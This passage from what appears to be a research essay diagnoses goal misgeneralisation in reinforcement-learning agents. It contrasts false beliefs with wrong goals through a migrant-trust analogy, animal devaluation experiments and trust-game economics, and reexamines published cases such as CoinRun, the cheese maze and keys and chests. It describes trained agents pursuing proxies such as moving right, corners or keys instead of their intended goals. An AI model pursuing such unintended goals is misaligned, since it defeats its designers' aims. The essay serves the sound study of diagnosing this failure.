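- In *transition revaluation*, the lake and the field pay what they did before, but the bridge now leads to the field and the gate to the lake.

Participants then choose between the castle and the tower. The tower is the right answer in both conditions because it now leads to $10. But *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* points out that participants haven't seen either starting picture since the first phase, so they have to work out the answer from what they learned about the later pictures.

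A planner with a full model of the sequences chooses the tower both times. Someone who has stored only a value for each starting picture has had no chance to revise those values, so they choose the castle both times. A successor representation gives a mixed result, as it did for the robot at the junction. Someone using one chooses the tower after reward revaluation but the castle after transition revaluation, because their stored prediction that the castle leads to the lake is out of date.

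In two studies, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changes in reward than to changes in the sequence of events. This is consistent with people relying partly on stored predictions, but a person who plans with a full model could show the same difference if she learned about rewards faster than about sequences. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulated such a learner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. A learning rate is the share of the gap between expectation and observation that each new observation closes. In our example, one observation would lower the lake's expected value from $10 to $1.90, but would lower the probability the learner assigns to the bridge leading to the lake from 1 to only 0.7. A second observation would bring that probability below a half.

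"Reward revaluation" changes what participants believe, so the name can mislead anyone looking for a wrong goal. The participants want money throughout, and they learn that the lake pays less of it. The rats' aversion, by contrast, changed how much they wanted the food. A participant who fails the transition test has the right goal and has seen the new facts, but still chooses according to an old prediction. The newcomer could do the same if she learned that local courts enforce small contracts but never connected this with paying a tradesman in advance.

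### The same tests for an AI agent

The simplest information test for an AI agent is to make the relevant fact visible. In a game, a researcher could put the target near the agent's starting position or show the whole level at once. If the agent then goes for the target, its earlier failure probably came from not knowing where the target was. If the target was already visible when the agent failed, the researcher has to supply the information another way.

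An experimenter could put the correct information in the input, as an arrow pointing to the coin or, for a language model, as a sentence in the prompt. The agent must already know how to use that kind of input. A CoinRun agent that has never seen an arrow will probably ignore it or react unpredictably. Adding arrows to the original training levels wouldn't help, because the coin was always on the right, so every arrow would have pointed the same way. Varying the coin's position would make the arrows useful, but it would also remove the ambiguity that caused the failure. The experimenter could instead teach the agent to follow arrows to something else whose position varies, such as a door, and use arrows to mark the coin only in the test.

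Changing the value of the outcome is harder. The rats needed only a large meal or an injection, and an engineer can rewrite the reward function of a planner that stores one separately. But a model-free policy has no separate reward function, so the researcher has to change the reward and train the agent briefly, then compare how quickly it adapts with how quickly a new agent learns the same task. An agent that uses its knowledge of the levels to pursue the new goal should adapt much faster, but it may also adapt faster just because it has kept useful skills such as jumping.

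A *conflict test* places the old cue and the intended target in different directions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level "distinguishing" when the true goal and the proxy goal require different behavior. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and rises to β after the shift. A conflict test uses only distinguishing levels, so β is 1. In CoinRun, the researcher might put the coin on the far left and the end wall on the right.

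This shows which of the two the agent follows but not why, because the edge-seeker and the mistaken coin-seeker both run to the wall. The researcher should run the same levels again with the coin's position supplied in a form the agent can use, and should add levels with only the coin or only the wall. An agent that ignores a coin when there is no wall may never have learned anything about coins.

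Better information can also make an agent's behaviour worse, as Ngo and colleagues warn about agents with a biased reward model. Suppose someone shows an agent a short cut past an obstacle, and the agent uses it to get away from the coin faster. The agent has clearly used the information, so its failure to collect the coin is better evidence of a wrong goal than if it had not reacted at all.

### False readings

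The newcomer may not believe what the researcher tells her. If she gives his figure of 0.8 a probability *q* of being right, and otherwise keeps her own figure of 0.3, her new estimate is 0.3 + 0.5*q*. With equal stakes, she trusts only if *q* is above 0.4. At *q* = 0.3 her estimate is 0.45, so she refuses just as B does, even though her only problem is still a false belief. The researcher can check whether she believes him by asking her to bet on something that depends on the same rate but where nobody can betray her, such as how many of ten lost wallets came back to their owners last month. Researchers who implant beliefs in language models need a similar check.

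Some agents can't retain the evidence they are given during a test. Feedforward policies have no memory, and a recurrent policy may lose its memory when an episode ends. If a researcher presents evidence in one episode and tests such an agent in the next, the agent will act as though it had never seen the evidence. The test can distinguish an outdated belief from a wrong goal only if the evidence is present when the agent chooses.

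A strong prior can have the same effect in an agent with a perfectly good memory. Suppose that the newcomer's prior is equivalent to having already met *N* strangers, 30% of them honest, and that 80% of the *n* strangers she now observes are honest. Her estimate is

(0.3*N* + 0.8*n*) / (*N* + *n*)

and it passes 0.5 when *n* is greater than two thirds of *N*. If *N* is 10, seven strangers are about enough. If *N* is 100, she needs about 67. After a test with 20 strangers her estimate would be only 0.38, and an observer who looked only at whether she trusted people would conclude that the evidence had made no difference. He should record her estimate as it changes, or lengthen the test. The mistaken coin-seeker's certainty is the extreme case, in which no length of test is enough.

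Information can also change a goal. If the researcher tells B the rate by introducing her to a dozen kind neighbours, she may come to mind betrayal less. She trusts strangers once *c* falls below 3, and at *c* = 2 she values trusting at 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. She would then respond to the introductions just as A would, although her belief about the rate hasn't changed. Asking for her estimate before and after the introductions would show that it had stayed at 0.8. A bare statistic is less likely to change her goal.

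The results of further training are especially hard to interpret because training adjusts all of an AI agent's weights together. If an agent collects coins after a little training on levels where they are placed randomly, it may have corrected a belief about where coins are, or it may have acquired a new goal. As a partial control, the researcher could train one copy of the agent only to predict where the coin is and reward another copy for getting it. If the first copy also starts collecting coins, a change in belief is the better explanation. If only the second does, the result is less clear, because the first may have learned to predict the coin's position without using that prediction to choose its actions.

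The value test can also give false readings. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) had 16 thirsty rats perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose solution. Half of them became ill immediately afterwards and the other half six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. The next day, in a test without sucrose, the rats in the first group did less of the second action, the one closer to the reward, than the others did, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately and half then tasted the sucrose again. The rats that had tasted it again also did less of the first action.

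The psychologist Robert Rescorla found that a single illness could reduce an action without any further tasting. Balleine and colleagues point out that Rescorla's rats, unlike those in their own earlier studies, did not have to push open a panel to reach the food, so the lever was closer to the reward. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever pressing in a test without food unless they had already eaten the pellets when less hungry. An experimenter who skipped this prior feeding could mistake a goal-directed rat for a habitual one. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that inadequate devaluation leads researchers to make the same mistake.

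Good studies therefore check the change itself. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* let mice drink a flavoured liquid for 45 minutes before the test and confirmed that they drank similar amounts whether or not it was the flavour they had worked for. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, people played 200 rounds of a game and then learned that the container for one type of coin was full, so more of those coins would earn them nothing. Each choice cost one cent, so someone acting on her goal should have stopped choosing that type, while someone acting from habit would have kept choosing it. The study hid the results of the choices and used a consumption test to check that participants had taken in the change.

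### Reading the results

The verdicts below apply to an agent that behaved badly before any change. "Improves" means that it then does what the intended goal requires.

| Information only | Value only | Both together | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | No change | Improves | False belief, as in Person A |
| No change | Improves | Improves | Wrong or unusual goal, as in Person B |
| Improves | Improves | Improves | Belief and goal both contribute, as in Person D, or the agent gives way to any intervention |
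| No change | No change | Improves | Belief and goal are each enough to cause the failure, as in Person E |
| No change | No change | No change | Neither: probably a habit or other fixed response |

The researcher can separate the two explanations in the third row by adding a sham change, such as telling the agent an irrelevant fact just as formally. D will still refuse, but an agent that gives in to any intervention will stop refusing.

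To call a false belief an outdated prior, the researcher also needs evidence that it was accurate in the old environment.

A verdict of "neither" requires the most care, because a failed intervention also leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The verdict is safe only if the agent passed the competence check, demonstrably received both changes and could use them. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. If the agent met these conditions and its behaviour still didn't change, the researcher should look for the features of the situation that trigger the response, instead of asking whether the agent has the wrong goal or a wrong belief.

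## The distrustful person in a high-trust society

Economists have measured most of the quantities in the newcomer's case, usually with the *trust game*. A sender receives some money and may pass any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies what she sends, and the stranger decides how much to give back. The two play once and anonymously, so the stranger can keep everything without consequences.

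In *Understanding Trust*, Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales ran the game with University of Chicago MBA students and analysed data from 502 of them. Each student could send up to $50, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The students also predicted how much a stranger would return for each possible amount, and earned money for accurate predictions. Other games measured how much risk they would accept and how readily they cooperated.

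The students sent $18.82 on average, and both beliefs and preferences affected the amount. A one-standard-deviation increase in what a student expected to get back raised the amount sent by 24%, and a similar increase in risk tolerance raised it by 17%. Students who cooperated more readily also sent more. But together, these measures explained only about 14% of the variation in what students sent. Some of the rest is probably the randomness of a single decision, but unmeasured causes could also account for much of it.

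Expectations predicted the amount sent only when the researchers asked about transfers of $20 or more. A student who sends $12.50 or less ends up at least as well off as the stranger even if the stranger returns nothing, so Sapienza and colleagues regard small transfers as closer to charity than to trust. Likewise, we would learn little about the newcomer's beliefs from whether they lend a neighbour a cheap screwdriver, and more from whether they pay a builder a deposit.

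Preferences and beliefs can also differ between countries. *On the Economics and Biology of Trust* (Fehr, 2009) describes a study by Michael Naef and colleagues in which more than 1,400 people in the United States and Germany played as senders. The Americans trusted more. They expected more from strangers, but were also less averse to risk and betrayal, and more of them did voluntary work. These differences explained the whole gap between the two countries, and about 90% of it when the researchers also accounted for socio-economic differences. A German who moved to the United States and trusted less than her neighbours might therefore have an outdated prior, different preferences, or both.

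In the same data, people's preferences had almost no effect on what they expected strangers to return. This suggests that a researcher can ask about beliefs without also picking up a dislike of being cheated, which is encouraging for the diagnosis. However, Naef and colleagues measured betrayal aversion indirectly, by asking people how far they would go to take revenge, and this could miss people who dread betrayal but have no wish for revenge.

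### The lowest odds people accept

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) measured betrayal aversion more directly. A participant could take 10 points for certain or trust a stranger. If the stranger honoured her trust, each of them got 15 points. If he betrayed it, she got 8 and he got 22. The researchers asked her for the lowest chance of the stranger honouring her trust that she would accept. If the share of strangers who had chosen to honour trust was at least that high, her own stranger's choice decided her payment. Otherwise, she got the 10 points.

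Other participants faced the same payoffs, but a draw from an urn replaced the stranger's decision. In one version, a second person still received the corresponding payoff, so the participant could care about that person's payoff but could not be betrayed. In another, there was no second person. The experiment involved 145 people in the Boston area. The average chance of the good outcome that participants required was 54% with a stranger, 32% with the urn and a second person, and 37% with the urn alone.

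*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) added students from five more countries, for a total of 833 participants. The table gives the average lowest acceptable probability in each game and the share of strangers who honoured trust.

| Country | Stranger decides | Chance decides, second person paid | Chance decides, no second person | Strangers who honoured trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
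| Brazil | 51% | 43% | 47% | 35% |
| China | 58% | 49% | 40% | 29% |
| Oman | 72% | 47% | 59% | 32% |
| Switzerland | 51% | 40% | 48% | 28% |
| Turkey | 49% | 33% | 40% | 46% |
| United States | 54% | 32% | 37% | 29% |
| All | 55% | 40% | 45% | – |

People demanded better odds from a stranger than from chance in every country, but the difference was statistically significant only in Oman, the United States, Turkey and Switzerland. The samples were small. In China, for example, 21 people answered for the stranger and 21 for the urn with a second person.

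To diagnose a refusal with this method, let *m* be the lowest share of honest strangers the newcomer would accept, and *r* the true share. She refuses when *p*, her estimate of *r*, is less than *m*. If *m* is no higher than *r*, learning the true share would change her mind. Otherwise, she would still refuse. Person A's *m* is 50% and the betrayal-averse Person B's is about 86%, so learning that *r* is 80% changes only A's decision.

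The experiments also suggest how unusual Person B is. Suppose people weigh each unit lost *w* times as heavily as a unit gained. Someone is then indifferent at *m* when

*m* × *g* = (1 − *m*) × *w* × *l*

Participants in these experiments could gain 5 points or lose 2, so the average answer of 55% implies a *w* of about 3.1 for losses to a stranger, and the answer of 40% implies about 1.7 for losses to chance. At the newcomer's equal stakes, a *w* of 3.1 gives an *m* of about 75%. An average participant in her position would therefore trust her new neighbours if she knew how honest they were.

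The margin is small, though. Anyone with a *w* above 4 would refuse at an honesty rate of 80%, which corresponds to an answer above about 62% in the experiment. The median answer for strangers was 60%, so a large minority probably answered that high. The Omani average of 72% gives a *w* of about 6.4 and an *m* of about 87%. These figures assume that people weigh losses the same way at other stakes, which may be wrong. But if they are even roughly right, a newcomer could well refuse strangers because of fairly ordinary preferences, and it would be a mistake to assume that her beliefs are the cause.

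### Betrayal or unknown odds

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, dispute the explanation for these results. In theory, a participant's lowest acceptable probability should not depend on how honest she expects strangers to be, but this holds only if she decides separately what she would do at each possible rate of honesty. She has to name one number before she learns the rate, so she may see the whole procedure as a single gamble with unknown odds. Her expectations and her attitude to unknown odds can then affect her answer. The paper gives numerical examples in which people with no betrayal aversion produce the same pattern of answers.

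This is a serious problem for the diagnosis, because comparing *m* with *p* no longer separates preferences from beliefs if *m* partly reflects *p*. Li and colleagues therefore used a different method, based on side bets. For each uncertain event, they found the known chance of winning a prize that a person valued as much as a bet paying the same prize if the event happened. Suppose the newcomer values a bet that a stranger is honest as much as a 25% chance of the prize, and a bet that he is dishonest as much as a 65% chance. One of the two bets must win, but her figures add up to only 90%. The missing 10% reflects a dislike of unknown odds rather than a low opinion of strangers.

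One study compared people's bets on nature, on other people's choices where betrayal was impossible, and on whether a stranger would honour their trust. It found no betrayal aversion. However, the possibility of betrayal made people less sensitive to differences in likelihood, so they acted as though the odds were closer to fifty-fifty. As a result, they preferred to bet on nature when a good outcome was likely and on a stranger when it was unlikely.

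If this insensitivity halved the distance from 50%, a newcomer who learned that 80% of strangers were honest would act as though the figure were 65%. If she were also a little averse to risk, she might still refuse. Her refusal would come from a common way of handling uncertain odds, rather than from a false belief or an unusual goal. Clear and repeated evidence might help her more than a single statistic, though this experiment did not test that.

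People seem to answer differently when a person rather than a machine decides their outcome. Researchers have not settled how much of the difference comes from fear of betrayal, and the answer depends on the experiment's design. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* varied how participants' uncertainty about the other person was resolved, to separate betrayal aversion from other influences such as loss aversion, and found that betrayal aversion had a substantial effect.

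A researcher also cannot use the newcomer's attitude to gambling as a substitute for measuring her aversion to betrayal. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* developed a way to measure betrayal aversion in individuals and found no significant relationship between their betrayal aversion and their risk aversion.

### What survey answers measure

Studies of migrants rarely use trust games. They usually rely on a survey question that asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you "can't be too careful" in dealing with people. A cautious person could reasonably agree with both, since she might think nearly everyone is honest and still be unwilling to take a small risk of a large loss.

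Fehr analysed similar questions from a large German survey and found that people who were more averse to risk, or more inclined to take revenge, gave less trusting answers. He concluded that the answers mix beliefs with preferences. Sapienza and colleagues found that the standard question mainly tracks beliefs, although risk tolerance also affected the answers. After correcting for noise in the survey measure, they estimated that students who said most people can be trusted expected to get back 50% more from a $50 transfer than other students. In *Trust as a decision under ambiguity*, Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2018) used a measure that removes the effect of attitudes to unknown odds, and also found that survey questions capture beliefs about others' trustworthiness.

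A migrant's survey answer is therefore reasonable evidence about her beliefs, but a small difference between two groups could come from preferences.

### After the move

Beliefs about strangers can change quickly when conditions change. Fehr describes an experiment in which he, Martin Brown and Armin Falk randomly assigned people to one of two artificial labour markets. Employers offered a wage and asked for a level of effort, but workers were free to choose how hard to work. In one market, workers kept the same identification number for all 15 rounds, so employers could rehire the good ones. In the other, the numbers changed every round. Where workers could earn a reputation, employers came to expect more effort and paid higher wages, and workers worked harder. In the other market, expected effort, wages and actual effort fell at first and then levelled off. Because assignment was random,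 the two groups should have started with similar preferences and expectations, so the difference came from the conditions.

Migration is a rough substitute for randomly assigning people to countries. *Does Generalized (Dis)Trust Travel?* (Dinesen, 2012) compared migrants who had moved from low-trust countries to northern Europe with people in the countries they had left, and found that the migrants were more trusting. *How Durable Are Social Norms?* (Helliwell, Wang and Xu, 2014) used Gallup surveys from more than 130 countries and found that migrants' trust depended mainly on conditions where they now lived. The level of trust in their country of birth also had an effect, about a third as large.

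Migrants' adaptation to the new country is what we would expect if distrust were largely an outdated prior that evidence can correct. The remaining influence of the old country is harder to interpret, because it could come from slow learning or from values that people keep after learning the facts. Helliwell and colleagues argue that migrants are not simply failing to notice their new circumstances, because they found no similar influence of the birth country on migrants' confidence in political institutions.

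That comparison is informative but not conclusive. A migrant has to deal with tax offices, schools and the police whether or not she trusts them, and she can follow the government in the news. But she can go decades without lending money to a stranger. Experience could therefore correct her beliefs about institutions while her beliefs about strangers stayed out of date, with no change in her values.

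Some of the old country's influence on trust persists in migrants' descendants. Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc, in *Inherited Trust and Growth* (2010), found that the trust of Americans descended from immigrants varied with their ancestors' country of origin and time of arrival. Martin Ljunge, in *Trust Issues* (2014), studied children of immigrants in 29 European countries and found that trust was passed down on the mother's side.

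These descendants can't have learned to distrust strangers by living among dishonest ones in the old country. Their parents may have told them that strangers cheat, which would be a false belief, or taught them to keep to the family as a matter of principle, which would be a value. If they were told that strangers cheat, that belief fitted the mother's environment but never the daughter's, so correcting it would mean correcting what she was told rather than what she experienced.

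People may also judge strangers by their own behaviour. Sapienza and colleagues found that students returned about 60 cents more when playing the stranger's part for each extra dollar they expected a stranger to return. Judging others by oneself is sensible among similar students, but it will mislead a migrant whose habits differ from her neighbours'.

### Selection and discrimination

People who migrate differ from those who stay. If migrants were already more trusting before they left, comparing them with the people who stayed exaggerates how much they changed. Suppose 30% of people in the old country say that most people can be trusted, but 45% of those who later emigrate do. If 55% of the emigrants say so after ten years abroad, the comparison suggests a rise of 25 percentage points, although the real rise is 10. The comparison can also understate the change, for instance if people leave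 because someone has cheated them and so start out less trusting. To measure the change properly, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they moved.

Comparisons between migrants from the same country who settled in different places have a similar problem, because trusting people may choose trusting countries. Ljunge's evidence is stronger in this respect because children don't choose where their parents settle, but the parents' choice may have been influenced by the same attitudes they passed on to their children.

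If the newcomer faces discrimination, her distrust may be justified. Suppose her neighbours honour trust 80% of the time with one another but only 45% of the time with people who have her accent. Her estimate of 30% is still too low, but the true rate is also below the 50% threshold, so she would be right to refuse. Telling her that the rate was 80% would give her a false belief.

A researcher should therefore find out how strangers treat people like the migrant, and compare her estimate with that. The usual survey question is about "most people", so it can't distinguish a migrant who misjudges her neighbours from one who accurately reports how they treat her. Some of the distrust that remains among migrants in these studies could be correct, so the total is only an upper limit on how much comes from outdated beliefs or inherited values.

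### Why the evidence may not arrive

Even without discrimination, the newcomer may learn very little about her neighbours. If she lends a tool and the borrower keeps it, she learns that she was wrong to trust him, but if she refuses to lend it, she never learns whether he would have returned it.

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning, in *Why So Cynical?* (2010), tested whether this difference keeps people too distrustful. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. Some learned after every decision whether the person was trustworthy, others learned this only when they had chosen to trust, and a third group received no feedback. Participants generally underestimated how trustworthy the people in the videos were, even when they were paid for accurate estimates. Those who received feedback on every decision became less cynical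 than the others, but feedback only after trusting did not have this benefit.

The extra feedback gave participants information without changing what they could win or lose, so the result is good evidence that part of their distrust was a false belief. It is weaker evidence about migrants, who may have held their beliefs for decades and who deal with people face to face. Not everyone underestimates strangers, since the Chicago students expected strangers to return 4 to 6 percentage points more of the money than the strangers actually did.

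Missing feedback can have a large effect. When the newcomer's prior had as much weight as observations of ten strangers, she needed to observe only about seven more to reach her threshold. But if she only learns about the strangers she trusts, she trusts nobody, so she learns nothing and her estimate stays at 30%.

Now suppose that a woman with an equally strong prior moves in the opposite direction, from a place where 80% of strangers are honest to one where 30% are. She trusts strangers and loses an average of 0.4 units per dealing. After about 15 dealings, her estimate of the share who are honest falls to 50%, and she soon stops trusting them. Her mistake ends after she has lost about 6 units. The newcomer, however, misses out on an average of 0.6 units with every stranger she turns away, and nothing in her own dealings corrects her mistake.

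In real life, the newcomer also sees how strangers treat other people. She may notice parcels left on doorsteps or hear that someone returned a colleague's wallet. She may also have to trust a stranger herself, such as a plumber when her kitchen is flooding. These experiences could explain why migrants adapt at all. Migrants should also adapt faster in places where honesty is easy to observe, or if their jobs require them to deal with strangers.

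Distrust can make strangers behave worse. Fehr describes an experiment he ran with John List in which the senders, chief executives and students, could threaten a small penalty if the stranger returned too little. Strangers returned significantly less when threatened, perhaps because they took the threat as hostile. If the newcomer insists on a penalty clause with every tradesman, they may treat her worse than they treat her neighbours. Her low estimate would then be roughly accurate about how tradesmen treat people who behave as she does, but wrong about how the same tradesmen would treat her if she trusted them.

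### Beliefs that become values or habits

The newcomer's survey answers would probably look the same whether her old precaution has since become a value or a habit.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could follow migrants from their arrival and measure three things each year: how often they think strangers honour trust with people like them, the odds they would accept from a stranger and from chance, and how they act in everyday dealings. The table gives the results expected after a migrant has had several years of good evidence.

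| Explanation | Estimate of honesty | Lowest odds she accepts | Everyday behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated prior | Approaches the true rate | Below the true rate | Begins to trust as her estimate passes her threshold |
| Avoidance has become a value | Approaches the true rate | Above the true rate for strangers, but not for chance | Keeps refusing, and goes out of her way to avoid dealings |
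| Avoidance has become a habit | Approaches the true rate | Below the true rate when she has time to think | Refuses when rushed, but often accepts after reflection |

If her estimate never approaches the true rate, she either has not seen the evidence or has not believed it, so it is too early to conclude anything about her values.

Demanding unusually good odds before trusting strangers would show that she has an unusual preference now, but she might have had it all her life rather than developed it from a belief. Age at migration could help researchers tell which. If years of justified caution turn into a value, people who left a low-trust country at forty should demand better odds from strangers than people who left at ten, even if both groups now think 80% of strangers are honest. Older people may be more cautious anyway, so researchers would need to compare each group with locals of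 the same age.

### How much of it is belief

The evidence suggests that a typical newcomer's distrust is mostly an outdated belief. Migrants' answers move most of the way towards those of their new country, and in the laboratory, better feedback alone reduces cynicism. But preferences also matter a lot. Among the Chicago students, risk tolerance had an effect about 70% as large as that of expectations, and many participants in the betrayal experiments demanded odds that an honest society might not meet.

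These results can't show what percentage of a newcomer's distrust comes from belief and what percentage from preference, because the two interact. A woman who underestimates how honest strangers are will still trust them if she accepts low odds, but a more cautious woman with the same estimate will trust no one. The trust games measured beliefs and preferences separately, but mostly among students or people in their own country. The migrant studies covered people who had moved, but their survey answers mixed beliefs and preferences, and the studies did not record how honestly strangers treated the respondents. For an individual newcomer, the most useful next step is to ask separately how likely she thinks strangers are to be honest and the lowest odds she would accept, and then to find out how strangers treat people like her.

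## Published examples of goal misgeneralisation, diagnosed again

A researcher can ask the newcomer how honest she thinks strangers are, but has to judge a trained agent from its behaviour and its network. The best-known examples of goal misgeneralisation date from 2021 and 2022. Langosco and colleagues published four of them, and *Goal Misgeneralization* added five. Other researchers have since repeated several of the experiments. The original researchers built many of the examples to show that a competent agent can pursue the wrong thing. They weren't trying to separate wrong goals from outdated beliefs, so most of the evidence on that question is incidental.

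### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues conclude that their CoinRun agent learned to move right. If the failure is instead one of belief, its goal is the coin, but it expects to find the coin at the end of the level or, as they suggest in passing, doesn't recognise a coin that has moved.

Making the coin invisible shows whether coins matter to the agent at all, because an agent indifferent to them should bump into visible and invisible coins equally often. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with a different agent, which earned nearly the same reward, averaged over ten training runs, whether or not the coin was visible. Armstrong and colleagues' agent got slightly more coins than their simple script, but they think this could just be because the agent was better at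 avoiding monsters and lava.

These results don't quite agree. The invisible coin is the better comparison, because a script that dies more often is a poor substitute for an agent that ignores coins. But the two invisible-coin tests used different agents, and the first may have had a weak attraction to coins that the second lacked. The second agent also had a recurrent memory, and the videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization* show it going to the end of the level and earning nothing before time runs out. If its goal had been the coin and it had only been unsure of the coin's location, it could have gone back to look, although nothing in training had taught it to search.

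Some evidence suggests that these networks don't recognise a moved coin. An earlier analysis of a published CoinRun network found an internal feature that seemed to detect coins. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) applied the same tools to levels with moved coins. Several features responded to coins, but some of these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none detected coins regardless of their surroundings. They considered the results inconclusive. The published network also ran past moved coins, so the failure was not limited to their own agents.

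In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the earlier analysis, pointed out that a moved coin could lose its influence on the network's estimate of future reward for two reasons. The coin feature might respond more weakly, which would be a failure to recognise the coin, or it might respond just as strongly but count for less in the estimate, which would be closer to not wanting the coin. He thought it was probably a mixture. The network had also trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the test images were less familiar to it than jbkjr and Langosco had realised. All of this concerns the estimate of reward, which the agent doesn't use to choose its moves.

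The agent most likely has a fixed tendency to move right, since it ran straight through a permeable end wall where an agent expecting a coin should have stopped. Confidence in this explanation can only be moderate because the agent may not have recognised the coin. To settle the question, a researcher could put the coin beside a copy of the end wall, up a side branch in the middle of a level, and make it visible in half of the trials. An agent that wants coins but recognises them only in familiar surroundings would take the branch more often when the coin was visible.

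### The cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse on mazes with cheese only in the upper right-hand corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained other agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, varying the size of the region between agents. To their surprise, the agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

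The maze network that Mini and colleagues examined may have the goal of reaching the corner, or it may have the goal of reaching cheese and a belief that the cheese is in the corner. The simplest version of the second explanation is hard to reconcile with the network's behaviour, because it sometimes went to the corner even though its cheese-tracking channels also registered cheese in places where cheese never appeared during training. When the researchers copied in the activity from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the network did not go to that location. They also found it harder to steer the network to squares far from the route to the corner. The network is therefore drawn to the corner even when it has information about the cheese, although later layers may discount that information because reward always came from the corner.

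*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* re-creates the experiment and provides evidence against the idea that the mouse can't recognise the cheese. Its agents received a grid of yes-or-no entries instead of pixels, so they didn't have to learn what cheese looks like in a picture. They still went to the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese somewhere else.

Suppose the cheese was outside the corner in 3% of the training levels. A cheese-seeker whose prior matched its training would start out 97% sure that the cheese was in the corner, but seeing the grid would correct it. An outdated prior can therefore explain the failure only if the agent also doesn't use the grid to locate the cheese. Training gives it little incentive to learn to do so, because if a perfect score is 1, always going to the corner loses at most 0.03 per level on average.

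A wrong goal or a habit of going to the corner is more likely than a false belief (moderate confidence). The devaluation test used on rats would help to check this. A researcher could put cheese next to the mouse's starting point, penalise the mouse for taking it until the mouse stopped doing so, and then return the mouse to ordinary mazes. If the mouse had been going to the corner only to get cheese, it should stop going there.

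### A yellow gem or a red line

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random. They then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to reach it. In an earlier version, which jbkjr and Langosco describe, an agent trained to find a yellow gem almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem.

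These agents seem to have learned to pursue yellow things. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the original test. The software shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent received it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time.

An agent can't choose a line it can't see. Imagine an agent with no preference, which goes to whichever object is visible and picks at random if both or neither are. It would choose the gem

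0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5) / 2 = 65%

of the time. Poor visibility could therefore account for a good part of the result, but probably not for all of the 89%.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both objects clearly visible in small mazes and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most of the agents trained on a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers used a green line instead, many agents preferred the line, but others, trained identically except for the random seed, preferred the gem.

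The proposed explanation is that a computer image stores yellow as a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and training doesn't favour any of these. An agent that uses the green channel will go for a green line, which looks to a human observer like a preference for lines. With black backgrounds, an agent's choice between green and red lines explained only 56% of the variation in how often it chose a yellow gem over a red line. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

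The later paper *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* also suggests that colour doesn't generally matter more than shape. In its mazes, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect.

It is hard to find a false belief to correct in this example. The agent could not work out from any fact about the maze whether the gem or the line is the right object, because that depends on the designers' intent, which the reward never showed. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. The agent has probably learned to respond to a colour channel, which is neither a false belief nor clearly a wrong goal. Confidence in this is fairly high for the small mazes and lower for the original ones.

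### Keys and Chests

In an environment Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019, an agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. Each chest takes one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. They then tested it with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which lowered its score because later rewards counted for less.

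They describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A commenter on the 2021 post suggested that the goal might instead be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. If so, the agent would still be pursuing the chests, but with a plan that suited the old levels.

Alternatively, the agent may hoard keys because it expects more chests than there are. Suppose it holds three keys and can see three chests and seven more keys. A fourth key is useless if those are the only chests, but it could open another chest if one turned up later. This expectation would explain why the agent collects too many keys. It explains less well why the agent leaves a chest unopened in the meantime, since an agent that expected more chests would still want to open the ones it could reach.

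The agent also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys, which the game displays in the top right corner. On either reading, the agent mistook the pictures for keys it could collect. But it already had enough keys to open the remaining chests, so an agent that pursued keys only to open chests would have had no reason to try.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports the same kind of failure in its own version of the keys-and-chests task, with 3 keys and 10 chests in training and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. Its agents also received a grid as input, from which the keys and chests could be counted.

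The agent probably values keys for their own sake or collects them out of habit, but confidence is low because nobody has tested what it expects. A researcher could use devaluation again, by starting the agent with a key in levels that contain chests but no other keys and penalising it for opening the chests. If the agent then stopped collecting keys in ordinary levels, it had wanted them only for the chests and had hoarded them earlier because of a mistaken expectation.

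### Shields after the monsters have gone

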